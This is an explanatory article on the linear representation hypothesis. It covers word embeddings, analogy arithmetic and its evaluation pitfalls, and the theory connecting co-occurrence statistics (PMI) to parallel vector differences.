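# Concepts as directions: early evidence from word embeddings, erasure and intervention experiments, and toy models

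## What it means for a concept to be a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent properties of their input as directions in a space of vectors. A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or image, in layers, each of which uses weights learned in training to turn one list of numbers, or vector, into another. A person who inspects these numbers one by one usually cannot interpret them. If the hypothesis holds for a concept such as gender or grammatical tense, elementary geometry is enough to find that concept inside the network, measure how strongly it is present, delete it, or change it and observe the output. Many researchers who study the inner workings of language models now assume the hypothesis is true, although its best-known early evidence came from much simpler systems.

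### Vectors, inner products and projections

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. One can picture a list of two numbers as an arrow from the origin of a plane to the point with those coordinates. Real word vectors have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show the operations that matter here. The table below gives invented vectors for the words man, woman, king and queen.

| Word | Vector | Component along g | Component along r |
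|---|---|---|---|
| man | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| woman | (5, 5) | 7 | 1 |
| king | (6, −2) | 2 | 6 |
| queen | (9, 2) | 7 | 6 |

Adding (3, 4) takes man to woman and king to queen. Dividing (3, 4) by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the unit vector g = (0.6, 0.8), which keeps the direction of the difference and discards its size.

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. When one of the two is a unit vector, the inner product is the other vector's component along that direction. The component along g is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 for man, 6 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 2 for king, and 7 for both woman and queen. The four words all differ from one another in both coordinates, but their components along g separate them by gender. Gender is a direction in this example because a weighted combination of the coordinates represents it, rather than any one coordinate.

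The unit vector r = (0.8, −0.6) is orthogonal (at right angles) to g, because their inner product is zero. Man and woman each have a component of 1 along r, while king and queen each have a component of 6, so r behaves as a direction for royalty. Each word's vector is the sum of its parts along g and r, so queen equals 7g + 6r.

The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For man and king it is 10 / (√5 × √40), or about 0.71.

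A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions. The weighted sums of r alone form a line through the origin. Projection replaces a vector with its nearest point in a subspace. The nearest point to both king and queen on this line is 6r = (4.8, −3.6). Projecting onto the line therefore deletes the gender component, and no computation on the projected vectors can distinguish the two words.

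### How a word gets a vector

A word embedding is a table that gives each word one fixed vector, learned from which words occur near each other. Word2vec, which a team at Google published in 2013, learns the table by predicting words from other words nearby. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions. The "continuous bag-of-words" version averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle. The "skip-gram" version uses the middle word to predict its neighbours, up to ten positions away on either side in the paper's experiments.

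Skip-gram gives each word two vectors, an input vector v for its role as the middle word and an output vector u for its role as a neighbour. The probability that word o occurs near word c is

P(o | c) = exp(u_o · v_c) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_c),

where the dot stands for the inner product and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the numbers so that words which do occur together have large inner products. The sum is expensive, since vocabularies run from a hundred thousand words to ten million. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, therefore introduced "negative sampling": for each true neighbour the program draws a handful of random words, between 2 and 20 depending on the size of the data, and training raises the inner product with the true neighbour while lowering it with the random ones.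 At no point does anyone supply information about what a word means.

GloVe, a method from Stanford (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), starts instead from counts of how often each word occurs near each other word in a large body of text. It then compares the resulting probabilities as ratios. In a collection of six billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), the probability of finding "solid" near "ice" was 8.9 times the probability of finding it near "steam". For "gas" the ratio was 0.085. The ratio was close to 1 for "water", which goes with both, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, so ratios far from 1 pick out the words that distinguish ice from steam.

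GloVe fits the inner product of a word vector and a context vector, plus one constant for each word, to the logarithm of the two words' co-occurrence count, with less weight on rare pairs. Subtracting the fitted equation for steam from the one for ice implies that the inner product of ice − steam with a context word should be the logarithm of a ratio: the context word's probability near ice divided by its probability near steam. This logarithm is about 2.2 for solid, −2.5 for gas, 0.3 for water and 0 for fashion. Pennington and colleagues chose vector differences because vector spaces are linear, so some of the linearity in GloVe is there by design.

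The same suspicion applies to word2vec, which is built only on an inner product. Mikolov and colleagues raised it themselves, and replied that linear word arithmetic also worked better with more training data when the vectors came from recurrent networks, which are highly nonlinear.

The skip-gram formula does not determine the angles between input vectors. If we double the second coordinate of every input vector and halve the second coordinate of every output vector, every inner product between an input and an output vector stays the same, and so does every predicted probability. In the four-word example, man becomes (2, 2), king becomes (6, −4), and their cosine drops from 0.71 to 0.20. The two gender differences both become (3, 8) and remain parallel. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the general point that this kind of stretching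 preserves parallel differences but not angles, so a cosine depends on the chosen inner product as well as the vectors.

Word embeddings also differ from the vectors inside a language model, a network that predicts the next token of a text. A word embedding has one vector for "bank", whether the word means a financial institution or the side of a river. A language model starts with a similar table of vectors, but its later layers compute a new vector at each position from the text around it. An activation is the vector that a layer produces for one input, so "bank" has different activations in different sentences and at different layers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and set of data. By that standard, finding a gender direction in a word embedding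 does not settle whether the twentieth layer of a language model has one.

### The formula for a linear representation

The usual statement of the hypothesis comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Each feature i has a direction W_i, and the activation h is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the strength x_i of its feature:

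h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

For example, queen decomposes into 7g + 6r. A vector may represent more features than it has coordinates, which is called superposition.

By itself, the formula rules out almost nothing. Any vector is a weighted sum of the coordinate axes, so if each coordinate may count as a feature, every representation is linear. The claim has content only if we restrict what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues require each feature to be understandable independently of the others, and they concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. They found no definition of "feature" that satisfied them, so they provisionally took it to mean a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a single neuron. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states its restriction mathematically. It writes the representation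 of an input x as f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are the feature directions and z(x) lists their strengths. The strengths must be nonnegative and sparse, with at most K nonzero for any input. A given set of activations can fail to meet these conditions.

In this hypothesis, "linear" describes only how features map to activations, however hard the features were to compute. Elhage and colleagues write that the features themselves are "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input". For example, a feature might be 1 when a sentence contains exactly one of the words "not" and "never", and 0 when it contains neither or both. No weighted sum of word counts can equal this feature, because if each word alone must contribute 1, the two together contribute 2, when the feature should be 0. Early layers of a network can still compute it with nonlinear steps, and a later layer can then store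 the result along one direction.

Elhage and colleagues argue that storing features as directions is efficient. A typical layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes each through a simple nonlinear function. If an earlier layer holds a feature along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step, with suitable weights. A feature in some curved arrangement would take several layers to recover. This makes linear storage plausible but doesn't prove that training produces it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats linear storage and linear access as separate assumptions and proves that nonlinear decoding achieves more than linear decoding from the same kind of storage.

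### Three claims under one name

People who call gender a direction may have any of three claims in mind:

- Pairs of inputs that differ only in gender have parallel differences, as man–woman and king–queen do above.
- A linear classifier, which is a rule that predicts a label from a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, can tell the gender of an input from its vector. Researchers call such a classifier a probe when they use it to test what a network encodes.
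- Moving an activation along the direction changes what the network does, for instance which pronoun it produces.

Park and colleagues formalized these three meanings in 2024. They are easy to confuse because in simple cases, such as the four-word table, a single vector serves for all three. In general, the vector is different for each meaning.

A linear classifier can succeed even when the differences between paired points are not parallel. Suppose one pair runs from (1, −1) to (6, 1) and another from (3, −1) to (−2, 1). The sign of the second coordinate classifies all four points correctly, but the differences are (5, 2) and (−5, 2), which have a cosine of −0.72 and so point in largely opposite directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a linear classifier's success does not guarantee a consistent direction for manipulating the concept.

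A classifier can also succeed even when moving the activation along its direction doesn't change the network's output. For example, a network might read a first name and continue with "she" or "he". Suppose one of its layers has the activation (1, 1) for every woman's name and (−1, −1) for every man's name, and the rest of the network writes "she" when the first coordinate is positive and "he" when it is negative. If we change the second coordinate from 1 to −1 for a woman's name, the network still writes "she". If we change the first coordinate instead, it writes "he". Only the first coordinate affects the output, but we can't tell that from accuracy, because a classifier on either coordinate scores 100%. Lee and colleagues distinguish "formation", whether a feature becomes readable, from "use", whether later computation depends on it.

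There is also a mathematical reason not to treat a classifier's weights as a direction of movement. If we double the second coordinate of each of the four words, the step from man to woman changes from (3, 4) to (3, 8). The classifier's weights must then change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.4) to give the same readings. The step and the weights were parallel, but the cosine between them is now about 0.81. Yao and colleagues point out that software stores both as lists of the same length, which makes it easy for researchers to interchange them. Interchanging them is legitimate only relative to a chosen inner product.

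### From distributed representations to a named hypothesis

The underlying idea is older than word embeddings. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted two ways for a network of simple units to represent things. In a local scheme, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed scheme, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Distributed schemes were attractive because they generalise automatically. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the chimpanzee pattern, the change also carries over to gorillas, because the gorilla pattern overlaps. Orthogonal patterns would keep the animals from interfering with one another, but would also prevent this generalisation. The chapter assigned its "microfeatures" to individual units, which are coordinates in geometric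 terms, and later work allowed a feature to be any direction in the space.

Neural language models learned word vectors from 2003 onwards, and in 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that, "somewhat surprisingly", many relations between words correspond to adding a fixed vector. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, popularised the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in its current sense in September 2022. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the phrase and found isolated earlier uses in 1976, 2001 and 2007, all in unrelated senses. They counted 2 new papers using it in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

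Those counts measure how widely the phrase is used and provide little evidence that the hypothesis is true. Lee and colleagues find that a substantial share of the papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method, without testing it. Authors also differ on whether it applies to all features (the strong version) or only some (the weak version).

### What each kind of evidence can establish

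Evidence for the hypothesis comes from several kinds of study, each suited to a different question. Researchers can test whether the differences between word vectors are parallel, and whether a direction matches human judgements, by solving analogies with arithmetic or comparing pairs such as he and she. These observations do not explain why the pattern arises. Mathematical derivations can show which statistics of text would force the differences to be parallel, but their conclusions hold only as far as their assumptions about text do.

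In removal experiments, researchers project a concept out of the vectors and then train new classifiers on what is left. The results can show how many directions the concept occupies, at least for linear classifiers. To test whether a network uses a direction, researchers use intervention experiments. They run the network on one input, replace part of its activation with the values from another input, and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis about the computation predicts.

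In all of these studies, researchers have to guess which features the network represents. They can avoid guessing by generating synthetic data from features they choose, training a small network on it, and observing directly how the network arranges those features. This leaves open whether large networks trained on real text arrange features the same way.

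## Observation: word analogies solved by adding and subtracting vectors

The best-known evidence that concepts are directions comes from analogy questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" To answer one, a program subtracts the vector for man from the vector for woman, adds the difference to the vector for king, and looks for the word whose vector is nearest the result. If the difference between the masculine and feminine words is the same for every pair, that word should be queen.

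The idea is four decades older than word2vec. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) treated concepts as points in a space where the distance between two points represents how dissimilar people judge the concepts to be. They proposed that a person answering "A is to B as C is to what?" chooses the option closest to the point that completes a parallelogram with A, B and C. The step from C to that point has the same length and direction as the step from A to B. They built their space from people's similarity judgements, whereas word embeddings are learned from text alone.

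### The recurrent-network experiment

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took word vectors from a recurrent neural network trained to predict the next word. The network reads text one word at a time and combines each new word with a vector that summarises the words before it. Each word has its own list of input weights, and this list is the word's vector. The training text was 320 million words of broadcast news, with a vocabulary of 82,000.

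The test consisted of 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, for example "good is to best as smart is to what?" If we write a question as a : b :: c : d, with d hidden, the program returns the word x with the highest value of

cos(x, b − a + c).

In the invented four-word table, woman − man + king exactly equals queen. With real vectors, the result hardly ever equals a word's vector, so the rule picks the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. The results table gives the percentage of correct answers by type of word. LSA (latent semantic analysis) is an older method that compresses a table of word counts, which here come from the same news text.

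| Vectors | Adjectives | Nouns | Verbs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA, 320 dimensions | 11.3 | 18.1 | 20.7 | 16.5 |
| Recurrent network, 80 dimensions | 9.3 | 5.2 | 30.4 | 16.2 |
| Recurrent network, 320 dimensions | 18.2 | 19.0 | 45.0 | 28.5 |
| Recurrent network, 640 dimensions | 21.0 | 25.2 | 54.8 | 34.7 |
| Several networks combined, 1,600 dimensions | 23.9 | 29.2 | 62.2 | 39.6 |

Guessing at random from the vocabulary would succeed far less than 1% of the time, so even 16% is far above chance. Nobody had trained the network on analogies. The best vectors still failed on most questions, and they did about twice as well on verbs as on nouns. On a smaller set of 6,632 questions, vectors from an earlier neural model, trained on less text, got only 5% right.

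### Which relations work

Scores rose quickly once researchers had faster methods and more text. The Google analogy test set, which Mikolov and colleagues released with word2vec, became the usual benchmark. It has 19,544 questions on 14 relations, some grammatical (walking and walked) and some factual (Athens and Greece). In 2014, Pennington and colleagues reported that GloVe answered 75% of the questions correctly.

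That figure overstates how well the method works, because the Google set covers few relations and has many more questions on some than on others. Two of its 14 categories pair countries with their capitals, and they make up 57% of the factual questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations, each with 50 pairs of words. Combining every pair with each of the other 49 gives 2,450 questions per relation, or 98,000 in total (the paper gives 99,200). The GloVe vectors they trained on about five billion words scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS.

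This gap is one reason why Lee and colleagues tie claims of linearity to stated conditions. The variation within BATS is even larger. Gladkova and colleagues plot GloVe's accuracy for each relation but give exact figures only for another model, which compresses co-occurrence counts and averaged 22.1%. The pattern of easy and hard relations was the same for both models. The table below uses those exact figures and averages calculated from them.

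| Type of relation | Average | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (forms of one word) | 45% | student–students 71%, follow–following 71%, strong–stronger 61% | following–follows 20%, follows–followed 25% |
| Derivation (a new word built from an old one) | 10% | create–recreate 24%, usual–usually 18% | life–lifeless 0%, provide–provider 2% |
| Dictionary relations (synonyms, opposites, parts, kinds) | 11% | up–down 33%, clean–dirty 19% | player–team 0%, car–engine 3% |
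| Facts about the world | 20% | Athens–Greece 77%, Bolivia–Spanish 28% | fox–den 0%, cat–kitten 2% |

Capitals and regular plurals, which are also in the Google set, scored high. Most of the relations that BATS added scored low, even though BATS accepts several answers to some questions. Grammatical regularity does not explain the difference, because adding "-less" to a noun is as regular as adding "-s" but scored zero. The male–female relation behind the king and queen example scored 25%.

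### The ban on returning a question word

These scores depend on a restriction that the formula leaves out. In practice, programs exclude a, b and c from the possible answers. This rules out nonsensical answers such as "man is to woman as king is to king", but it can also make the method succeed when the differences between words are not parallel at all.

For example, suppose that scream has the vector (10, 0), screaming has (10, 3), and debugging − debug is only (0, 1). For the question debug : debugging :: scream : ?, the rule gives (10, 1). This point is 6 degrees from scream and 11 degrees from screaming, so the unrestricted answer is scream. The ban removes scream, and the answer becomes screaming if no other word is nearer. Now suppose that debugging − debug is (0, −1), the opposite direction. The rule gives (10, −1), about 22 degrees from screaming. If every other word is further away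 than that, the answer is still screaming, and the program counts it as correct.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often this matters. He used skip-gram vectors trained on web text and Wikipedia, and the questions in the Google set. When he lifted the ban, the nearest word to b − a + c was c (scream in the example above) in 93% of cases and b in another 5%. Linzen accepts that people would rule out the question words too, but objects that part of the success then comes from a rule built into the program rather than from the geometry of the vectors.

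He therefore compared the usual method with simpler ones that keep the ban but ignore part of the question. The simplest ignores both a and b and returns the nearest neighbour of c. With the vectors that did best overall, the full rule answered 60% of questions correctly and the simplest method about 24%. Adding b to c without subtracting a gave about 31%. So the difference between a and b does contribute, but much less than the 60% score alone suggests.

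For some relations, adding the offset contributes very little. The nearest neighbour of a singular noun was its plural 70% of the time, without any arithmetic. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still found the right plural in 45% of cases, much as in the invented example. The high score for plurals is therefore mainly due to a noun and its plural appearing in similar contexts.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the test on BATS with published GloVe vectors. Without the ban, the most likely result was again c. In derivation and factual questions, the program sometimes returned b (in under 30% of cases) and hardly ever returned the correct answer. They conclude that the offset is typically too small to move c to a different word.

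If so, the method should succeed mostly when the answer is already close to c. Rogers and colleagues found that, with the ban in place, accuracy fell steadily as the similarity between c and the correct answer fell. For nearly 40% of the questions that the rule solved, c and the answer were within ten neighbours of each other. For over 40% of those on which it did poorly, more than 90 other words were closer to c than the answer was. Accuracy was 59% for inflection, 26% for factual relations and 8% for derivation. (The paper prints these as 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08%, evidently meaning proportions.) The vectors for "man" and "woman" are close because both words appear with verbs such as "sit", "sleep" and "drink", whereas "happy" and "happiness" are different parts of speech and appear with different words.

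The ban can also lower a score. In "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the correct answer is white, which the program is not allowed to return.

### The rule as three similarities

Levy and Goldberg had already given a reason why closeness matters so much. In *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014), they rewrote the rule without any differences between vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had scaled every word vector to length 1, so the cosine of two words is simply their inner product. For a candidate answer x,

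cos(x, b − a + c) = (x·b − x·a + x·c) / ‖b − a + c‖,

where ‖b − a + c‖ is the length of the combined vector. This length is the same for every candidate and so cannot affect which one wins. The rule therefore picks the x with the highest value of

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c).

For man : woman :: king : ?, the method searches for a word that is similar to woman and king but dissimilar to man. Queen is a good candidate on all three counts, which explains the answer without a parallelogram. This description shows that the method needs only ordinary similarity between words, which researchers had measured for decades. It does not refute the geometric description, because the two are algebraically identical.

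Levy and Goldberg then asked whether the vectors had to come from a neural network. They built a second set directly from counts in Wikipedia, about 1.5 billion words of text. Each coordinate stands for one context, meaning a particular word at a particular position within two places of the target. For example, one coordinate records how strongly a word is associated with having "majesty" immediately before it. The value in that coordinate is

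max(0, log [P(w, k) / (P(w) P(k))]),

where P(w, k) is the probability of finding word w in context k, and P(w) and P(k) are the probabilities of each on its own. The value is positive when the word and the context go together more often than they would by chance, and zero otherwise. With a vocabulary of 189,533 words there are roughly 760,000 coordinates, but half of the words have 415 or fewer that are not zero.

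These sparse vectors are easier to interpret than those of word2vec. Multiplying the vectors for "Berlin" and "Canberra" coordinate by coordinate shows which contexts the two words share, and "embassy" and "consulate-general" rank near the top. For "taller" and "tallest", "skyscraper" ranks near the top. The words in each pair share many contexts, and no single coordinate represents what they have in common.

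The sum of three similarities also worked on the sparse vectors. It answered 45% of the Google questions correctly, compared with 63% for word2vec vectors trained on the same text. Levy and Goldberg attributed much of the gap to how the rule adds its terms. One large similarity can outweigh the other two, as in "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" The table gives the similarities for two candidate answers in the sparse vectors.

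| Candidate | To England | To London | To Baghdad | Sum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

Iraq is about 1.6 times as similar to England as Mosul is, since both are countries. But these numbers are small, and Mosul's closeness to Baghdad decides the sum. Levy and Goldberg's alternative multiplies and divides:

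cos(x, b) × cos(x, c) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001).

The small constant prevents division by zero. Cosines between word2vec vectors can be negative, so for these they first rescaled each cosine to lie between 0 and 1. A product responds to ratios, so being 1.6 times as similar to England counts for as much as being 1.6 times as similar to Baghdad. Iraq now wins. The change helped both kinds of vector, and it helped the sparse ones far more:

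| Vectors and rule | Grammar questions of 2013 | Google set |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, sum | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Sparse counts, sum | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| word2vec, product | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| Sparse counts, product | 56.8% | 68.2% |

With the product rule, plain counts did about as well as word2vec, better on capitals and worse on most verb forms. Levy and Goldberg conclude that the network preserves a regularity already present in the co-occurrence statistics of text rather than discovering a new one. Later theoretical work starts from the same statistics. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) note that an analogy survives even when every word pair that exemplifies it is deleted from the counts.

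The network in the 2013 experiment could have passed the test with just a good summary of which words occur near which others, so its success does not show that it had a special way of storing gender or tense.

### What accuracy can show about parallel differences

The differences b − a and d − c are parallel if they point the same way, but the analogy score does not measure the angle between them. It counts an answer as correct if d is nearer to the landing point than any other permitted word. That depends on the angle, the lengths of the two differences, and which other words are nearby. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) lists four earlier studies that found the standard score to mix several properties of an embedding in this way.

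The margin over the crude methods is therefore the most informative number, and it can rank embeddings differently from accuracy. Linzen compared skip-gram vectors trained with two, five and ten words of context on either side. The two-word vectors had the lowest accuracy, 53%, but that was 42 points higher than they scored when the answer was simply the nearest neighbour of c. The ten-word vectors scored 58%, only 33 points higher than they did with the nearest neighbour. By this measure, the two-word vectors gave the strongest evidence for consistent offsets.

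Linzen also ran the questions backwards. If the step from debug to debugging equals the step from scream to screaming, the return steps are equal too, so a test that measured only the offset should give the same accuracy in both directions. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average. It dropped from 90% to 53% for common capitals, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. Across relations, the drops had a correlation of 0.72 with changes in the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour method, so the words near the answer explain a good part of them. For cities and states, the steps also cannot all be equal, because cities such as Chicago and Springfield have different vectors but the same answer, Illinois.

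Levy and Goldberg tested direction alone by choosing the x for which x − c has the highest cosine with b − a, ignoring distance. With the whole vocabulary of 190,000 words to choose from, this answered 14.5% of the Google questions from word2vec vectors and under 1% from sparse counts. For man : woman :: king : ?, the rule tends to find something feminine but not necessarily royal. It did much better on a different task, in which a program rates how well each word pair in a list fits a relation, such as whether wife and ring are related as king and crown are. Comparing directions scored 45% on this task, against 38% for the usual sum. Direction therefore holds information about the relation, but not enough to find the right word in the whole vocabulary.

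Rogers and colleagues give a small example that separates the effect of the offset from that of the neighbourhood. They asked for the word that is to marry as reacquire is to acquire, then repeated the question with nine other verbs and their "re-" forms in place of acquire and reacquire. The distance from marry to remarry is the same in all ten questions, so only the offset can change the answer. One pair, apply and reapply, gave remarry. The others gave marries and marrying three times each, and fiancée, betrothed and eloped once each. The margins were often narrow (eloped scored 0.52 and remarry 0.51), but the ten offsets differ, even though the relation follows a simple rule.

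Failure on an analogy is as hard to interpret as success. Some questions have no single answer. If trout goes with river, lion might go with den, savanna or zoo. In other cases the vectors contain the relation but the rule doesn't recover it. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) attribute much of the problem to the peculiarities of individual words. Averaging the offset over many pairs, instead of relying on one, improved accuracy. Combining similarity to c with an estimate of whether a candidate belongs to the right class of words improved it further, by up to 30% for some embeddings and relations. For king, this method looks for a similar word that a trained classifier also places among words for women. On BATS, Rogers and colleagues found it much more accurate than either the sum or the product, and it did equally well with or without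 the ban.

That result is good evidence that a classifier can predict the class from the vectors. It is weaker evidence that the differences between word vectors are parallel, because a classifier doesn't need them to be. A concept can therefore be readable along some direction despite a low score on BATS. A high score on the Google set also doesn't rule out offsets that are far from parallel.

Measuring how parallel the differences are requires comparing them directly. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* describes work by Fournier and colleagues (2020) that did this with other measures. Word pairs in the same relation had differences that were more alike than those of mismatched pairs, so the regularity is real. But the differences still tended to be closer to orthogonal than to parallel.

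## Theory: why co-occurrence statistics produce parallel differences

Levy and Goldberg found that analogies can be solved about as well with plain co-occurrence counts as with word2vec, so theories of the parallel differences start from the counts. Researchers largely agree on how training turns counts into vectors, but they disagree about which property of text makes the differences parallel.

### What word2vec computes

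Levy and Goldberg filled their sparse vectors with values of pointwise mutual information (PMI), replacing the negative ones with zero. PMI compares how often two words occur together with what chance predicts:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))].

*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) proved that skip-gram with negative sampling, the usual form of word2vec, approximates a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values without computing the table.

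The argument takes one pair of words at a time. Let x be the inner product of the word vector for w and the context vector for c. Negative sampling trains the program to tell true neighbours from randomly drawn words, and the program's estimate that a pair is genuine is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Suppose that a pair occurs 8 times as often as chance predicts, and that the program draws k = 5 random words for each true neighbour. For every 8 appearances as true neighbours, the pair then makes 5 appearances as a random draw. The best estimate is 8/13, which requires x = log(8/5), or about 0.47. For any pair, the best value is

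x = PMI(w, c) − log k.

*Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of the training objective to zero. So word2vec implicitly factorises the PMI table, with every entry lowered by log k. Factorising a table means writing it as a product of two others, which here are the list of word vectors and the list of context vectors.

The proof assumes that training can set each inner product without changing the others. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes that this requires at least as many dimensions as there are words, but real embeddings have only a few hundred. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) derives the same factorisation without that assumption, but a few hundred dimensions can still only approximate the table.

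The formula gives a meaning to the difference between two word vectors. For words a and b and any context vector c, the log k terms cancel:

(b − a) · c = PMI(b, c) − PMI(a, c) = log [P(c | b) / P(c | a)].

The difference therefore encodes the same log ratios that GloVe is designed to fit. Pennington and colleagues had conjectured that analogies depend on these ratios. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved the conjecture for word2vec vectors that reproduce the table exactly. If P(c | queen) / P(c | king) equals P(c | woman) / P(c | man) for every context word c, then queen − king and woman − man have the same inner product with every context vector. If the context vectors also span the space, the two differences must be equal. Conversely, equal differences imply equal ratios.

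An exact parallelogram thus occurs exactly when certain co-occurrence ratios in the text are equal. This equivalence does not explain why the ratios should be equal, or why analogies work when the ratios are only roughly equal.

### A four-word example

Give king, queen, man and woman two attributes each: r is +1 for royal words and −1 for the others, and f is +1 for female words and −1 for male ones. Suppose that the PMI of two words with attributes (r, f) and (r′, f′) is

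0.64rr′ + 0.36ff′.

Words then occur together more often if they agree on an attribute, and royalty matters more than gender. (For the probabilities to add up to 1, every entry would have to be 0.26 lower, which makes no difference to the analogy.)

| Word | r | f | Vector (0.8r, 0.6f) | r·f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | +1 | −1 | (0.8, −0.6) | −1 |
| queen | +1 | +1 | (0.8, 0.6) | +1 |
| man | −1 | −1 | (−0.8, −0.6) | +1 |
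| woman | −1 | +1 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1 |

The inner product of any two of these vectors is exactly the PMI of the two words. Each attribute adds its own term to the PMI and so gets its own coordinate. Changing male to female adds (0, 1.2) to a word's vector, whether or not the word is royal, so king − man + woman is (0.8, 0.6), which is the vector for queen.

Without the logarithm, the parallelogram breaks. The co-occurrence ratio itself is e^(0.64rr′) × e^(0.36ff′). Because rr′ and ff′ can only be +1 or −1, this multiplies out to

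1.29 + 0.73rr′ + 0.45ff′ + 0.25(rf)(r′f′).

Vectors with these inner products need four coordinates: (1.14, 0.85r, 0.67f, 0.50rf). The last coordinate of king − man + woman is −0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1.5, but queen's is +0.5. The result is therefore 2.0 away from queen and only 1.7 from king. No weighted sum of r and f can equal their product, for the same reason that no weighted sum of word counts could detect "exactly one of *not* and *never*".

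Each term in the formula is a pattern across the four words, multiplied by itself. For instance, the royalty pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1). These patterns are the eigenvectors of the table, and their eigenvalues measure how much each contributes. The best way to compress a table into K dimensions is to keep the K patterns with the largest eigenvalues. If we keep three here, the r·f coordinate disappears and the analogy is exact again. If we keep only two, the gender coordinate disappears too, and king and queen have the same vector.

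### Earlier explanations

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*, derive the pattern from a model of how text comes about. At each moment the topic is a vector c of length 1, which drifts in small random steps. The probability of the next word being w is proportional to exp(c · v_w), so words whose vectors point towards the current topic are more likely. The model also assumes that word vectors point in all directions equally. The sum of exp(c · v_w) over the vocabulary is then close to a constant Z for nearly every topic, and averaging over topics gives

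log P(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖² / 2d − log Z,

log P(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖² / 2d − 2 log Z,

where d is the number of dimensions. Subtracting the logarithms of P(w) and P(w′) from that of P(w, w′) leaves PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d. Unlike Levy and Goldberg's proof, this works with far fewer dimensions than words.

The approximation is rough, however. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors to PMI values from Wikipedia, the average error was 17%. The best answer to an analogy question usually beats the runner-up by a small margin, so errors of this size could make the method choose the wrong word. They argue that the method still works because the errors average out. The difference between two word vectors has to match a log ratio for each of the n words in the vocabulary, but it has only d coordinates. Unrelated errors mostly cancel, as they do when one fits a straight line to many scattered points.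 They prove that the relative error shrinks to about √(d/n) of its original size, or roughly one fifteenth for 300 dimensions and their vocabulary of 68,430 words. Low dimension therefore helps analogies in this theory, whereas Levy and Goldberg's proof needs high dimension.

Tests on Wikipedia supported some of the assumptions. For 1,000 random topics, the sum over the vocabulary mostly stayed within 10% of its mean. Arora and colleagues also looked for a direction shared by the differences in each relation of the Google test set. On average, a difference had a cosine of 0.51 with the best shared direction and 0.035 with the next best. They treat the first as the direction of the relation and the rest as noise. By that reading there is a lot of noise, since two differences that share only this direction would have a cosine of about 0.51², or 0.26. This agrees with Fournier and colleagues'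 finding that differences within a relation are closer to orthogonal than to parallel.

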